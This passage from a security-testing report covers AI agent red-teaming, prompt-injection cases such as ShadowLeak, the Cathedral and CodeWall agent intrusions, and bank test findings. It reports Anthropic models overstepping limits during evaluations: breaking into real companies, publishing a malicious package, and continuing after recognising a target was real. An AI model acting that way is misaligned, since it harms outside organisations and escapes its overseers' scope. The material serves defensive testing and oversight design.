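Testers should measure an agent's resistance to repeated attempts directly instead of calculating it from its resistance to a single attempt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses a convenient measure, the share of scenarios in which an agent resists the first *k* attempts by an attacker who adapts. A supplier that reports this figure for one, ten and 100 attempts gives a buyer much more useful information than a single rate, because the buyer can choose the figure that matches its own limits on attempts.

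### What a copied workplace leaves out

None of the three studies includes real finance staff. A simulated payment system can show that an agent sent a request, but not whether a tired colleague would approve it. The 80% figure in the last step of the fraud example could only come from observing real staff.

Permissions are also tidier in a simulation. Researchers give each agent only the tools a task needs, whereas a real company may have forgotten connections like the Drift token that Zscaler left active. Chen and colleagues copied the products in detail, but not any particular company's settings. They let attackers plant text only where an outsider could realistically put it, which is sensible, but real companies sometimes give outsiders access to other places by accident.

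Messy data can hinder or help an attack. In an inbox with ten years of messages, the assistant may never retrieve the fraudster's email, but old files may contain passwords or out-of-date instructions that help the attacker. Dingeto and Leeney found a small version of this problem in twelve of their early scenarios, which referred to records that didn't exist. Some agents reported that the record was missing, while others invented a substitute, and the researchers had to rewrite the scenarios.

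The same model can behave very differently in another setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a desktop computer, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200 attempts. With extra safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was 57.1%.

Above all, nobody was defending the copied systems, so an attack success rate doesn't show whether a security desk would have noticed the attack at the second step or a month later. A simulation can estimate the chance that a model follows a planted instruction, which takes hundreds of runs, while a live test like the banks' can examine the people and permissions around the model.

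Chen and colleagues spent about 16,000 hours of expert time and $120,000 on AI usage, but their platform is open source, and a company can copy fewer than 50 services. The clerk's employer could start with copies of its mail, ticketing and supplier records, and give the assistant the same permissions it has in the real workplace.

### Retesting after a model update

A model update can undo a finding or a repair. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes an attack that one model accepted but GPT-5.4 recognised and refused. A company that switched between those two models would get the opposite result without changing anything else.

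Replaying old attacks is a reasonable first check, but it can greatly understate the risk. When NIST tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed attacks for the new version, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the red teamers had not practised on. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original attacks worked about four times as often on Sonnet 5 as on GPT-5.5, but Sonnet 5 was much safer than GPT-5.5 once the attacks were adapted, so a company that chose between them by replaying old attacks would have picked the less safe model.

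NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers more than 250,000 attack attempts on 13 models, and every model fell to at least one. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. This probably explains why replays mislead most after an improvement. Old attacks should be a reasonable way to detect that a new model is weaker, but they should reveal little about the remaining faults of a stronger one.

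A retest after an update could go as follows:

1. Restore the copied systems to the state they were in for the original test, and keep the same permissions and the same definition of success.
2. Replay the old attacks many times. Two successes in 50 attempts, compared with five in 50 before the update, could easily be chance.
3. Give the testers a fixed amount of time to develop new attacks for the new model, and report those results separately.
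4. Run the ordinary tasks again, because a model that refuses more attacks may also refuse more work.
5. If the supplier changed the agent software at the same time, test the old software with the new model where possible, to find out which change made the difference.

Keeping some scenarios private also helps. Dingeto and Leeney do not publish their main set, because developers might train models on it, and a good score would then reflect memorisation rather than resistance to attacks. A company's own scenarios remain useful in the same way as long as they stay out of suppliers' training data, so the contract for the assistant should state whether the supplier may train on test conversations.

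## Outside tests run by AI agents, and tests that reached the wrong targets

A copy of a workplace lacks the forgotten connections and careless suppliers of a real one. Testers can find these by attacking the real company, and in 2026 two startups reported doing so with AI agents that did most of the testing. That year, Anthropic also found that models it had meant to test only against simulated companies had broken into real ones. The agents mostly used well-known techniques, so readers can learn more from these cases about permission, limits and supervision than about the attacks themselves.

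### How Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had entered some of Anthropic's internal systems. As in the Drift case, the agents got in through a supplier, by exploiting flaws in third-party software that Anthropic uses for administration and sales. The Washington Post made this public on 26 October, when it described a draft of Cathedral's report. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's findings, reports that the agents found a way in after less than 12 hours.

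According to Cathedral's draft, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic user account records. It said they had not reached its AI code, its model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) or customers' conversations with Claude. Chowdhary (2026) notes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that nobody has independently settled the differences between the two accounts.

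The 12-hour figure comes from Cathedral. Anthropic says Cathedral had already spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Both could be true if Cathedral started counting when it turned to the suppliers' products, but then the figure would cover only the successful part of a longer attempt. The failure is also useful to know about because companies that sell security tests have little reason to publicise the systems they couldn't break into.

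This case also provides some evidence about defenders, which most of the public cases lack. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it" and that the company shut off access the same day. That is a better result than in many earlier cases, but it is unclear from the statement what the monitoring flagged, how long the agents had been inside, or whether "the same day" means the day of the alert or of Cathedral's report. An alert at the first login would be much more useful than one after the agents had opened the salary records.

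Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. 凤凰网 reports that it disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed their repairs, and that it informed federal officials. Cathedral notified the suppliers but, for security reasons, did not name them publicly.

### What Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about

Cathedral ran its agents under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, a standing invitation for outside researchers to find and report flaws, usually for a reward. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules and of failing to disclose everything it did inside the company's systems. Cathedral replies that it followed good practice in security research and accessed as little data as possible, but this doesn't address whether it disclosed all its actions. The published accounts don't identify the rules Cathedral is accused of breaking, so outsiders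 can't judge who is right.

The two companies also disagree about how much the finding matters. Cathedral's draft describes a serious gap between new attack methods and the defences around America's most sensitive technology, and presents the case as a warning to other companies. Anthropic says this exaggerates the implications for national security. An unnamed Trump administration official sided with Cathedral, telling the Post that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, China might not be far behind.

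Both companies have an interest in the answer. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and at least three federal agencies have hired it. Former staff of DOGE, the government's cost-cutting body, founded the company months before the test, and investors value it at $1.4 billion. Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data, and it was already in conflict with the administration over military uses of its models.

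Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at Cognition and a former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, has less at stake. He reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he considers the problem significant and says that outside applications connected to a company's systems are a difficult problem for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

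That seems a fair reading. It supports Cathedral's claim to have found something important, but it doesn't establish that a foreign spy could have gone on to steal a model. None of the published accounts describes a route from the HR and sales systems to the model weights, or mentions whether the Slack messages contained passwords or keys, which the Drift thieves searched for in stolen support cases. A scenario-led test could have placed a dummy file among Anthropic's most sensitive systems and let the testers try to reach it, with a control team managing the risk. A bug bounty programme is poorly suited to that, because researchers are usually expected to stop once they have proved a flaw exists.

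### CodeWall and McKinsey's Lilli assistant

Eight months earlier, another startup, CodeWall, had used an agent to attack Lilli, the AI assistant that McKinsey consultants use to search the firm's research and analyse documents. CodeWall sells automated security tests. Its *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes an attack on 28 February 2026 with no login, no inside knowledge and no person directing the agent. CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March and published its account on 9 March.

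McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the central facts, but most of the striking figures come from CodeWall alone.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Lilli had a security flaw, which McKinsey repaired within hours of confirming it | Both companies |
| The agent gained full access to Lilli's database within two hours | CodeWall |
| The attack cost about $20 in model use | CodeWall's founder |
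| 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts were accessible | CodeWall |
| An attacker could have rewritten the assistant's standing instructions | CodeWall |
| There is no evidence that CodeWall or any other outsider accessed client data | McKinsey, after an investigation supported by a forensics firm |

Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, considers the flaw credible but the scale unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or other evidence for its figures, which could refer to records the agent retrieved or simply to rows in the database. Kiledjian wants testers to distinguish data they could have reached from data they opened and data they copied out. CodeWall called the 46.5 million messages "accessible", but a later article, *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026), states that the agent accessed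 them.

McKinsey's statement also covers only client data and confidential client information, so it does not rule out that the agent read employees' records. CodeWall says its agent saw live data and could read the search histories of individual employees. Both accounts could be true if none of those records concerned clients, though consultants' searches probably often do. According to ig.technology, McKinsey also said that the files themselves were stored separately and were never at risk. CodeWall's figure of 728,000 may therefore refer more to a list of files than to their contents.

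Ordinary security controls failed. Parts of the service did not require a login, and one of them had a SQL injection flaw. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed the problem for more than two years. McKinsey has not confirmed this. Neither company mentions any alarm at McKinsey before CodeWall's email, so there is no evidence in either account that the defenders noticed the agent.

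According to CodeWall, McKinsey kept Lilli's standing instructions in the same database as the chats, and the agent could have changed them. This made the flaw more dangerous in an AI product, because an attacker could have distorted the advice that Lilli gave to the whole firm without changing its code. CodeWall warns that such a change would leave no trace in the logs. Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because some organisations record every change to a database or keep earlier versions of the instructions.

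An organisation can find out which description fits its own assistant. The control team could make a harmless, approved change to the standing instructions, such as a different greeting, and measure how long it takes for someone to ask who made it.

### Whether a public policy gives permission

CodeWall relied on McKinsey's published policy for researchers who find security flaws. Price told The Stack that following the policy "(in our view) counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines". He added that CodeWall requested safe harbour, a promise of no legal action, when it reported the flaw. By then the agent had already finished, so an objection from McKinsey could not have stopped the test. McKinsey seems to have cooperated, since Price says its staff corrected CodeWall's article and agreed on the publication date.

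*Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* treats the attack as part of McKinsey's disclosure programme, but describes the programme as covering "designated" systems. Kiledjian found no confirmation that Lilli's live database was one of them, and argues that a disclosure policy does not give blanket permission to explore a production database. McKinsey's statement doesn't address the question. McKinsey's quick cooperation shows that it welcomed the report, but not that it had authorised everything the agent did.

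A supervised bank test avoids most of this uncertainty because both sides approve written rules of engagement before it starts. A company's public policy for outside testers has to be general enough for thousands of strangers, and the company may not know when one of them starts testing. One advantage is that the defenders are unprepared, but no control team is available to answer a tester's question at night or tell the security desk that an intruder is harmless.

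Anthropic also can't give permission on behalf of suppliers. Cathedral told the suppliers about the flaws it found, but the published accounts don't mention any supplier agreeing to a test beforehand. If a supplier runs the software on its own servers, an attack meant for one customer could affect others.

An organisation with a public programme could settle some of these questions in advance by stating in its policy whether researchers may use autonomous agents, which systems and suppliers they may attack, and when they must stop and call someone. An agent could then work from an exact list of permitted targets instead of inferring permission because a policy exists.

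### Anthropic's tests that reached real companies

Cathedral and CodeWall intended to attack the companies they entered, but other tests have reached unintended targets. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents.

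Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. Four of the six affected the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents. All three involved test environments run by or with Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models.

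The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, with the flag hidden on another machine. The targets were supposed to be fictional.

| Model | How it reached a real organisation | Damage | What it did when the target appeared real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional company shared its name with a real website | The model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued |
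| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package on a public registry | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used stolen login details to go further into a security company's network | Considered the possibility, then talked itself out of it |
| An internal research model | It could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 others | It broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

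The security company in the second row was an unintended victim. Its scanner routinely downloads new packages to check them for malware, and ran this one. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later decided that the environment was staged, partly because the date was in 2026, and did not revisit that conclusion.

### Why the limits failed and nobody noticed

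Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions also didn't limit where the models could look for the flag, because everyone assumed there was nothing beyond the simulation.

Falsely telling the model that it had no internet access may have been worse than telling it nothing, because this gave it a reason to treat every real system it found as part of the simulation. A realistic appearance didn't show that a system was real, since test designers deliberately make simulated companies look real. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly explained which systems were in scope. That may be right, but it hasn't been tested, and Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that its target was real.

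The earliest incidents took place in April, and Anthropic discovered them in late July. Several groups could have noticed sooner:

- Anthropic and Irregular had not checked every path to the internet before the tests, and were not monitoring the logs in real time. Anthropic says both could also have reviewed the records more thoroughly.
- The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions. At the end of July it was still trying to reach the third.
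- The registry's automatic security system removed the malicious package after about an hour. It protected other users, but did not lead anyone back to the test.

The models were also running without the monitoring and misuse filters that Anthropic applies to its public products. Anthropic reasonably left these out because it wanted to measure what the models could do unaided. It says the usual safeguards would have blocked these attacks. Without them, the main protection was the network boundary, which was open.

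Anthropic began the review on 23 July, saw suspicious records the same day and halted all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified all three incidents. The evidence from April had been in its files for about three months, but Anthropic had no reason to search them until then.

Escapes occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This is not very reassuring, because the rate could be far higher among runs with an open internet connection and an unreachable target. The review does not report how many runs had a working connection, or how many gave the model any reason to use it.

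### A change in Anthropic's explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) On this view, the models did what they were asked to do, but they had false information about their surroundings.

By September Anthropic had changed its position. *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company had restarted its tests under new rules, adjusted its training, and attributed the incidents partly to misalignment, meaning that the models' behaviour was at fault as well as the security. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents, one more than the July review. It concludes that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted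 evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

The later explanation fits the evidence better, because a misconfigured network explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it continued after recognising where it was. In July Anthropic found it somewhat encouraging that only the newest of the three models stopped, but warned that three uncontrolled incidents were too few to support a firm conclusion. Anthropic was right to be cautious, because each model had a different task and saw different evidence, and the newest model had already broken in before it stopped.

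A test organiser would take much the same precautions under either explanation. The organiser can close a network connection today, but has to assume that any model might misjudge what it is attacking.

### What changes when the tester is an agent

A human tester who reaches a stranger's network by accident will usually understand that the contract does not cover it, but an AI agent's judgement is much less dependable. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) quotes Kok Tin Gan, co-founder of the security company NyxLab, as saying that people who give an AI a goal and let it choose the method "should not be surprised" when it goes outside the intended scope. Gan recommends controlling what authority agents have and which actions need approval.

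**Limits on targets.** Software outside the model has to enforce the scope, as with the bank agent's spending limits. A gateway could block all of the agent's connections except those to agreed addresses. If the agent found a new target, the gateway would hold the connection until a named person had checked who owns the target and added it to the list. Before each run, the organiser should also try to reach an unlisted address from the agent's machine, which might have exposed Anthropic's misconfiguration at once. In a simulation, designers can use web addresses reserved for testing, which nobody can register, so that a fictional company never shares its address with a real one.

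These limits can cause a test to miss weaknesses. A completely sealed environment would never have revealed the route that Cathedral found through Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic asks for a wider discussion of how to balance the realism of internet access against the danger. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent work freely in a copy of the systems, and to allow it onto live ones only where the organisation and the relevant suppliers have agreed. Even then, an approved address can lead somewhere unexpected, as Microsoft's forwarding services did in EchoLeak.

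**Live supervision.** Tests run by AI agents need supervision while they are running, because weekly reports, as in a bank exercise, would be far too slow. CodeWall says its agent had finished in two hours, and the package that Mythos 5 published reached 15 systems in about an hour. Reading everything afterwards is also impractical, because 141,006 records at five minutes each would take one person almost six years of full-time work.

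Supervisors therefore need automatic alerts for a few events, such as a connection outside the list, a new account with an outside service or personal data appearing. They could also search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a target is real. That would probably have caught all four Opus 4.7 runs, because the model wrote down its suspicion each time. The network alerts should come first, though, since a model may not write down everything that matters.

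Only one of Anthropic's three models stopped by itself, so a person must be able to stop an agent without its cooperation, by cutting its network connection and cancelling its logins rather than asking it to stop. An automatic limit of a few dozen targets would have stopped the research model long before it had scanned 9,000.

A package that an agent has published can keep running on other people's machines after the agent is stopped. The organiser should therefore forbid agents from taking such irreversible actions on live networks. The target also needs a way to stop the test. Anthropic could end Cathedral's access because the agents were in systems it controlled, but a small supplier might not know whom to call.

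More complete logs could have narrowed both disputes over the startups' tests. If the gateway had kept a log that neither the agent nor its operator could edit, Anthropic and Cathedral could have compared it with Cathedral's list of disclosed actions. In the McKinsey case, such a log could have shown which records the agent opened and which it only counted. Such logs should record Kiledjian's three categories separately.

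Complete logs are a risk because they may contain the target's secrets. The two sides should agree on who holds the logs and when to delete them, and should check what the model's supplier keeps. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new service for business customers that monitors for misuse without retaining their data. That protects confidentiality, but a tester who used it would have to keep a separate record of the run.

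CodeWall's agent had a smaller role in choosing McKinsey than the publicity suggests. Price had asked a model for prominent organisations with public disclosure policies, and CodeWall writes that "we decided to point" the agent at Lilli. People set the criteria and launched the attack, so they should answer for it. CodeWall nonetheless presents the target as its agent's choice and as a preview of how attackers will behave. Kiledjian objects that a system that decides whom to attack raises serious questions about authorisation and liability.

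Responsibility was less clear in Anthropic's tests, where two companies misunderstood each other about whether the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good attitude after an accident, but a contract should assign responsibility beforehand. It should name the person who approves each target, the person who checks the network boundary and the person who watches the run, and state which company pays if the agent harms an outsider.

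The testing software needs protection as well. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (June 2026) found that automated testing tools share security weaknesses. An attacker who took over such a tool could get its logins and its notes on every flaw it had found. If the accounts clerk's employer used a testing agent, it should run the agent on a separate machine, give it accounts that expire when the test ends, and list it among the non-human identities that an attacker could use against the company.

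## What bank tests reveal about prevention, detection and response

Supervised tests at British financial firms provide much more evidence on how defenders perform than Anthropic's brief statement about Cathedral does. The tests show which parts of a defence tend to fail, although their findings aren't about AI systems. An organisation can adapt the method to measure its own defences.

### What testers found in 13 assessments

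CBEST is the UK's counterpart to TIBER-EU. The Bank of England and the other UK financial regulators publish pooled CBEST findings each year. The 2025 review covers 13 assessments at banks, insurers, asset managers and firms that run financial infrastructure.

The regulators grouped the weaknesses that testers exploited into five areas. The table's last column illustrates how each weakness might appear around the accounts clerk's assistant.

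| Area | What testers exploited | A similar weakness around the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and data | Unpatched or inconsistently configured systems, and poorly encrypted data | An old mail connector that nobody updates |
| Identity and access | Weak or badly stored passwords, and accounts with too much access | An assistant account that can open every mailbox |
| Detection and response | Poorly tuned alerts, and data leaving unnoticed | No alert when the assistant sends a file outside the company |
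| Network security | Too little separation between important systems, or between development and live ones | A trial version of the assistant that can reach real supplier records |
| Staff culture and training | Employees who fell for phishing, and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling | A helpdesk that resets the clerk's login for a stranger |

The testers most often played states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deceived staff or an insider. All three have counterparts in AI systems. The Drift thieves got in through a supplier. Attackers deceive an assistant with a planted email much as they deceive an employee with phishing. An assistant that follows a stranger's instructions resembles an insider because it has legitimate access.

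The review counts 469 "successful tactics", or about 36 per assessment. The figure must include many repeats, because MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which the regulators used, has far fewer than 469 tactics. The regulators don't report how many attempts failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate. They also don't report how many of the 469 set off an alarm, which matters because a tester can move to a new system successfully and still alert the security desk.

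### Comparison with earlier years

The 2023 and 2024 reviews give no count of assessments, but they describe some failures of response that the 2025 review leaves out.

| Review | Gaps in detection and response | Strengths in detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2023 | Missing logs or logs kept too briefly, too few specialists for complex responses, and incident tickets that were too easy to read | Some defenders removed attackers before they could affect important services |
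| Bank of England, 2024 | Weak detection of intruders and of data leaving, a lack of communication channels during incidents, and failure to contain testers after detecting them | None listed |
| Bank of England, 2025 | Poorly tuned alerts, weak detection of data leaving, and poor inspection of network traffic | None listed |

The table doesn't show whether defenders improved or got worse. Different firms may take part each year, and the regulators list common or significant gaps without counting them. The 2023 strengths could each come from a single firm, since the regulators say they drew their examples from individual findings. Containment may be missing from the 2025 list because firms got better at it, or because the regulators emphasised other problems. Exposed passwords, poorly separated networks and staff who reveal too much appear in all three years, so these problems are persistent.

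According to the 2024 finding on containment, defenders noticed the testers but couldn't get them out, so a test score that recorded only "detected" would have made the defence look much better than it was. The regulators also warned that poor communication channels can let an intruder watch defenders organise their response. This risk could be greater in a company whose AI assistant searches internal chat. If an attacker can influence that assistant, responders should coordinate on a channel it can't read.

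Firms also rate their own use of threat intelligence as part of each assessment. In 2023 and 2024 they gave low marks to the day-to-day work of collecting and distributing it. In 2025 most rated this their strongest area, and scores in every area exceeded the firms' own targets. That could reflect real progress, a different group of firms or generous marking. The testers' successes are better evidence, because they don't depend on firms rating themselves.

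### What the published results leave out

The CBEST reviews pool their results, so a reader can't tell whether one bank failed in all five areas or several banks failed in one area each. They give no detection times and no separate findings on the AI systems that firms run. The 2025 review discusses AI mainly as something attackers use. In a July letter to Parliament about AI and cybersecurity, Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, explained that some information about individual firms' defences is supervisory and cannot be made public. That is a good reason to withhold a bank's name, but a weaker one for publishing no detection times.

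CISA has published firmer numbers from a 2023 test of one unnamed US federal agency. Its red team got in through an unpatched server and went unnoticed for about five months. The testers told a few trusted people at the agency about the server soon after getting in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch and did not investigate the server thoroughly enough to find out who had already got in. This was a single test of an ordinary network, so it doesn't establish how quickly defenders usually work.

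### Scoring each action

An organisation that wants to know how well its own defenders perform has to score its own test. One workable method is to take the red team's log and ask six questions about each action in it:

1. Did a control block the action? Record which control it was. A model that happens to ignore a planted instruction and a rule that forbids the action both count, but the rule is more likely to work next time.
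2. Did any system log it? Check that the entry survived and that the defenders could find it.
3. Did an alert reach a person or trigger an automatic response?
4. Did anyone understand what was happening? An analyst who closes the alert as a false alarm, or blames the clerk for an odd ticket, has not understood it.
5. Did the defenders contain the attack? The red team should check by trying to use any access it has left.
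6. Did the owner of the failed control repair it? Count the repair only after a retest.

The first question measures prevention, the next three measure detection, and the last two measure response. The scorer should also record how long after the action each alert, correct diagnosis, containment and repair came. The clocks have to agree, because a detection time of six minutes means very little if the testers' clock is four minutes slow.

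The table below gives invented results for two companies that tested the same kind of assistant. The flag was a change to a dummy supplier's bank details, and each test began when the assistant retrieved the planted email.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Reached after 40 minutes | Not reached |
| Blocked | No | Yes, because the model ignored the instruction |
| Logged | Yes | Yes |
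| First alert | 6 minutes | None |
| Understood | 25 minutes | Never |
| Contained | 55 minutes | Never, and the email stayed in the mailbox |
| Repaired and retested | 12 days | Never |

Company B did better at prevention because the testers never reached the flag. But its defenders didn't notice the attack, and a fraudster could keep rewording the email until it worked. Company A failed to prevent the attack, but its defenders traced the ticket to a stranger's email, paused the assistant and restored the record within an hour. If Company A was due to pay suppliers the next morning, it would have lost nothing.

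The same 55 minutes would have been too slow if the flag had been a confidential file sent outside the organisation, because nobody can undo that. Containment time should therefore be compared with the time at which the harm becomes irreversible, which may come before or after the testers reach the flag.

Averages can also mislead. Suppose the red team takes eight actions and the defenders notice three of them, after 5, 10 and 15 minutes. An average detection time of ten minutes looks excellent but leaves out the five actions that nobody noticed. Reporting that the defenders detected three of eight actions within 15 minutes is much harder to misread.

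The control team can also distort the times. If it stops a defender from calling the police, the report should state when, and any later times should be treated with caution. The team should also avoid ending the response early to protect the rest of the test, because the organisation would then learn how quickly its staff notice an intruder but not whether they can remove one.

### Purple teaming and retests

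The scores show where the defence failed, and purple teaming helps the red and blue teams find out why. For each action the defenders missed, the two teams compare logs to find the first point at which detection or response broke down. If there was no log entry, someone has to turn on logging or keep the logs for longer. If there was an entry but no alert, the blue team needs a new rule or a better-tuned one. If an analyst dismissed the alert, it may have lacked the context to look serious. If the analyst understood the alert but couldn't cut off the assistant's access, they lacked the authority or tools to do so.

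The blue team can then change a rule and have the testers repeat the action immediately. It should also run the new rule on ordinary activity. If a company's assistants take 20,000 actions a day and the rule wrongly flags 0.5% of them, analysts will get 100 false alarms a day and probably stop reading them.

A successful replay shows only that the tools can catch the action, because the defenders in the room know what is coming. A later retest without warning, preferably at a different time of day, is better evidence of whether an analyst would catch it on a busy night.

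The Bank of England's 2025 review advises firms to check that their fixes work in practice and reduce their exposure, not just record that they have been installed. It also strongly encourages firms to use a different testing company for each CBEST assessment, and regulators will ask firms that don't to explain why. This makes sense for the next full test, because new testers bring new methods. The original testers may be better for checking a particular fix, because they know exactly what they did in the first test.

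### Records of an agent's actions

In its section of the 2025 review, the National Cyber Security Centre recommends logs that cover user activity, system activity and network traffic, with a way to detect anyone who alters or deletes an entry. The advice on detecting tampering is worth following because the Drift thieves deleted the record of their export job at Cloudflare.

An AI agent needs more detailed records. An ordinary log might show that the clerk's login opened a ticket at 10:14, which would be accurate but would not reveal whether the clerk, the assistant or a stranger's email was behind it. To answer that, investigators would need most of the following:

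| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Whether the clerk asked for anything like this |
| Each retrieved source, with its version and author | Which text could have carried the instruction |
| The model version and standing instructions | Whether a later retest examines the same system |
| Each tool call, with its inputs and result | What the agent did, whatever its reply claimed |
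| The identity used for each call | Whether the agent acted through the clerk's login or its own account |
| Each approval, with the name, the time and what was on the screen | Whether the right person made an informed decision |
| Each change to the agent's memory | Whether the instruction could return later |

The approval record would have been important in the ServiceNow case, where the attacker could use the same false identity to give an order and confirm it. A log entry reading "approved by administrator" would have made the confirmation look legitimate. Investigators would also have needed to know how the software checked the administrator's identity.

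All records from a single run should share one reference number, so that an investigator can trace the altered supplier record back through the ticket and the tool call to the stranger's email. The investigator should then find every other run that retrieved the same email, along with anything those runs changed or stored. Without this second search, responders might clean up the clerk's ticket and miss two others.

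Even a complete list of tool calls may not identify the cause. As Matsuoka points out, a tampered model, a poisoned memory, a malicious add-on and a one-off injection can all leave the same trail of actions. Each cause needs a different repair. Replacing the model, for example, does not remove a malicious add-on. Restoring a backup made after the attack began can even bring the problem back.

Keeping all this text creates a new target, because the log may contain extracts from every confidential document the assistant has read. The 2023 CBEST finding about incident tickets illustrates a similar risk. A company could keep the full text in a restricted store for a few weeks, then keep only document references and digital fingerprints (short codes calculated from the text). If someone later deletes the original email, investigators could use the fingerprint to check whether a surviving copy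 matches, but not to recover the missing text. The CBEST reviews don't suggest how long to keep logs of an agent's actions, and the right period probably depends on how long an attack could go unnoticed.

### ShadowLeak and evidence held by the supplier

A company can keep good records and still lack the ones it needs. In September 2025 the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, a flaw in Deep Research, an agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT that gathers information and writes reports. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions to someone who had connected the agent to their Gmail account. When the user asked the agent to research their inbox, it read the email, followed the instructions and sent personal information to the attacker. OpenAI had fixed the flaw before Radware published its findings.

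ShadowLeak resembles EchoLeak, but the data left by a different route. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the final request, which the company's network might have recorded, whereas in ShadowLeak the agent made it from OpenAI's servers. Security software on the user's computer or the company's network could not inspect the data, because it passed through neither on its way to the attacker.

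A blue team could score zero on such a test without making a mistake. The mail service might have logged the agent reading messages, but the user had asked the agent to do that. The supplier would have the record of where the data went, if it kept one.

Customers should therefore find out before an incident which records they can get. The contract could require the supplier to provide records of the tool calls, outside connections and retrieved sources for any run, within a fixed number of hours. A control team can test this without attacking anything. It could ask the agent to do a harmless task that involves one outside website. It would then give the security desk the time of the run and ask which sites the agent contacted. If the desk needs three days and two support requests to find out, the company could expect similar delays in a real leak.

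### Google's questions for defenders

Better records won't help if they arrive too late. *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (Fabian, August 2026) warns that an attacker's AI agents can often finish before a human analyst has time to read the alert. Fabian says defenders now need to ask whether they can tell employees' legitimate agents from an attacker's, whether their detection systems work close enough to real time, and whether their corrective controls have to wait for a person.

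The article is partly a forecast, and Fabian acknowledges that concrete intelligence about what attackers are building is limited. Fabian expects attackers to differ in how they use agents. Ransomware gangs want speed and can tolerate mistakes, while spies may not trust an unpredictable agent with access they worked hard to get. A test that imitates a gang should therefore measure how quickly defenders respond, and one that imitates a spy should give more weight to whether they notice the intrusion.

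Telling a hostile agent from a legitimate one is especially difficult after an indirect prompt injection, because they may be the same program. The clerk's assistant could summarise mail at 9:00 and follow a fraudster's instructions at 9:05, with the same login and from the same address. Defenders would have to compare what it did with what the clerk had asked for. A test should mix the red team's actions with plenty of ordinary agent activity, and the score should include legitimate runs that the defenders stopped by mistake.

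A company can calculate whether its security desk will see an attack in time. If an attack takes eight minutes and the logs reach the desk every 15 minutes, the desk will often see nothing until the attack is over. The company would have to deliver the logs faster, slow the attack down or block the final step. Adding analysts would not solve the problem, because they would receive the logs no sooner.

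Fabian's question about people is harder, because automatic responses also make mistakes. Software could reasonably pause one assistant or hold one ticket by itself, since these actions cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. But most companies would want a person to decide whether to shut down a payment system. Attackers might also trigger the automatic response on purpose to disrupt work. A company could begin by automating the less disruptive actions and extend the list as its tests show how often the software is wrong.

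### The Bank of England's plans for AI scenarios

UK regulators share the concern about speed. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may find and exploit software flaws faster than firms can react, leaving firms less time to detect and contain attacks. In November the regulators made a similar point in non-binding advice, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

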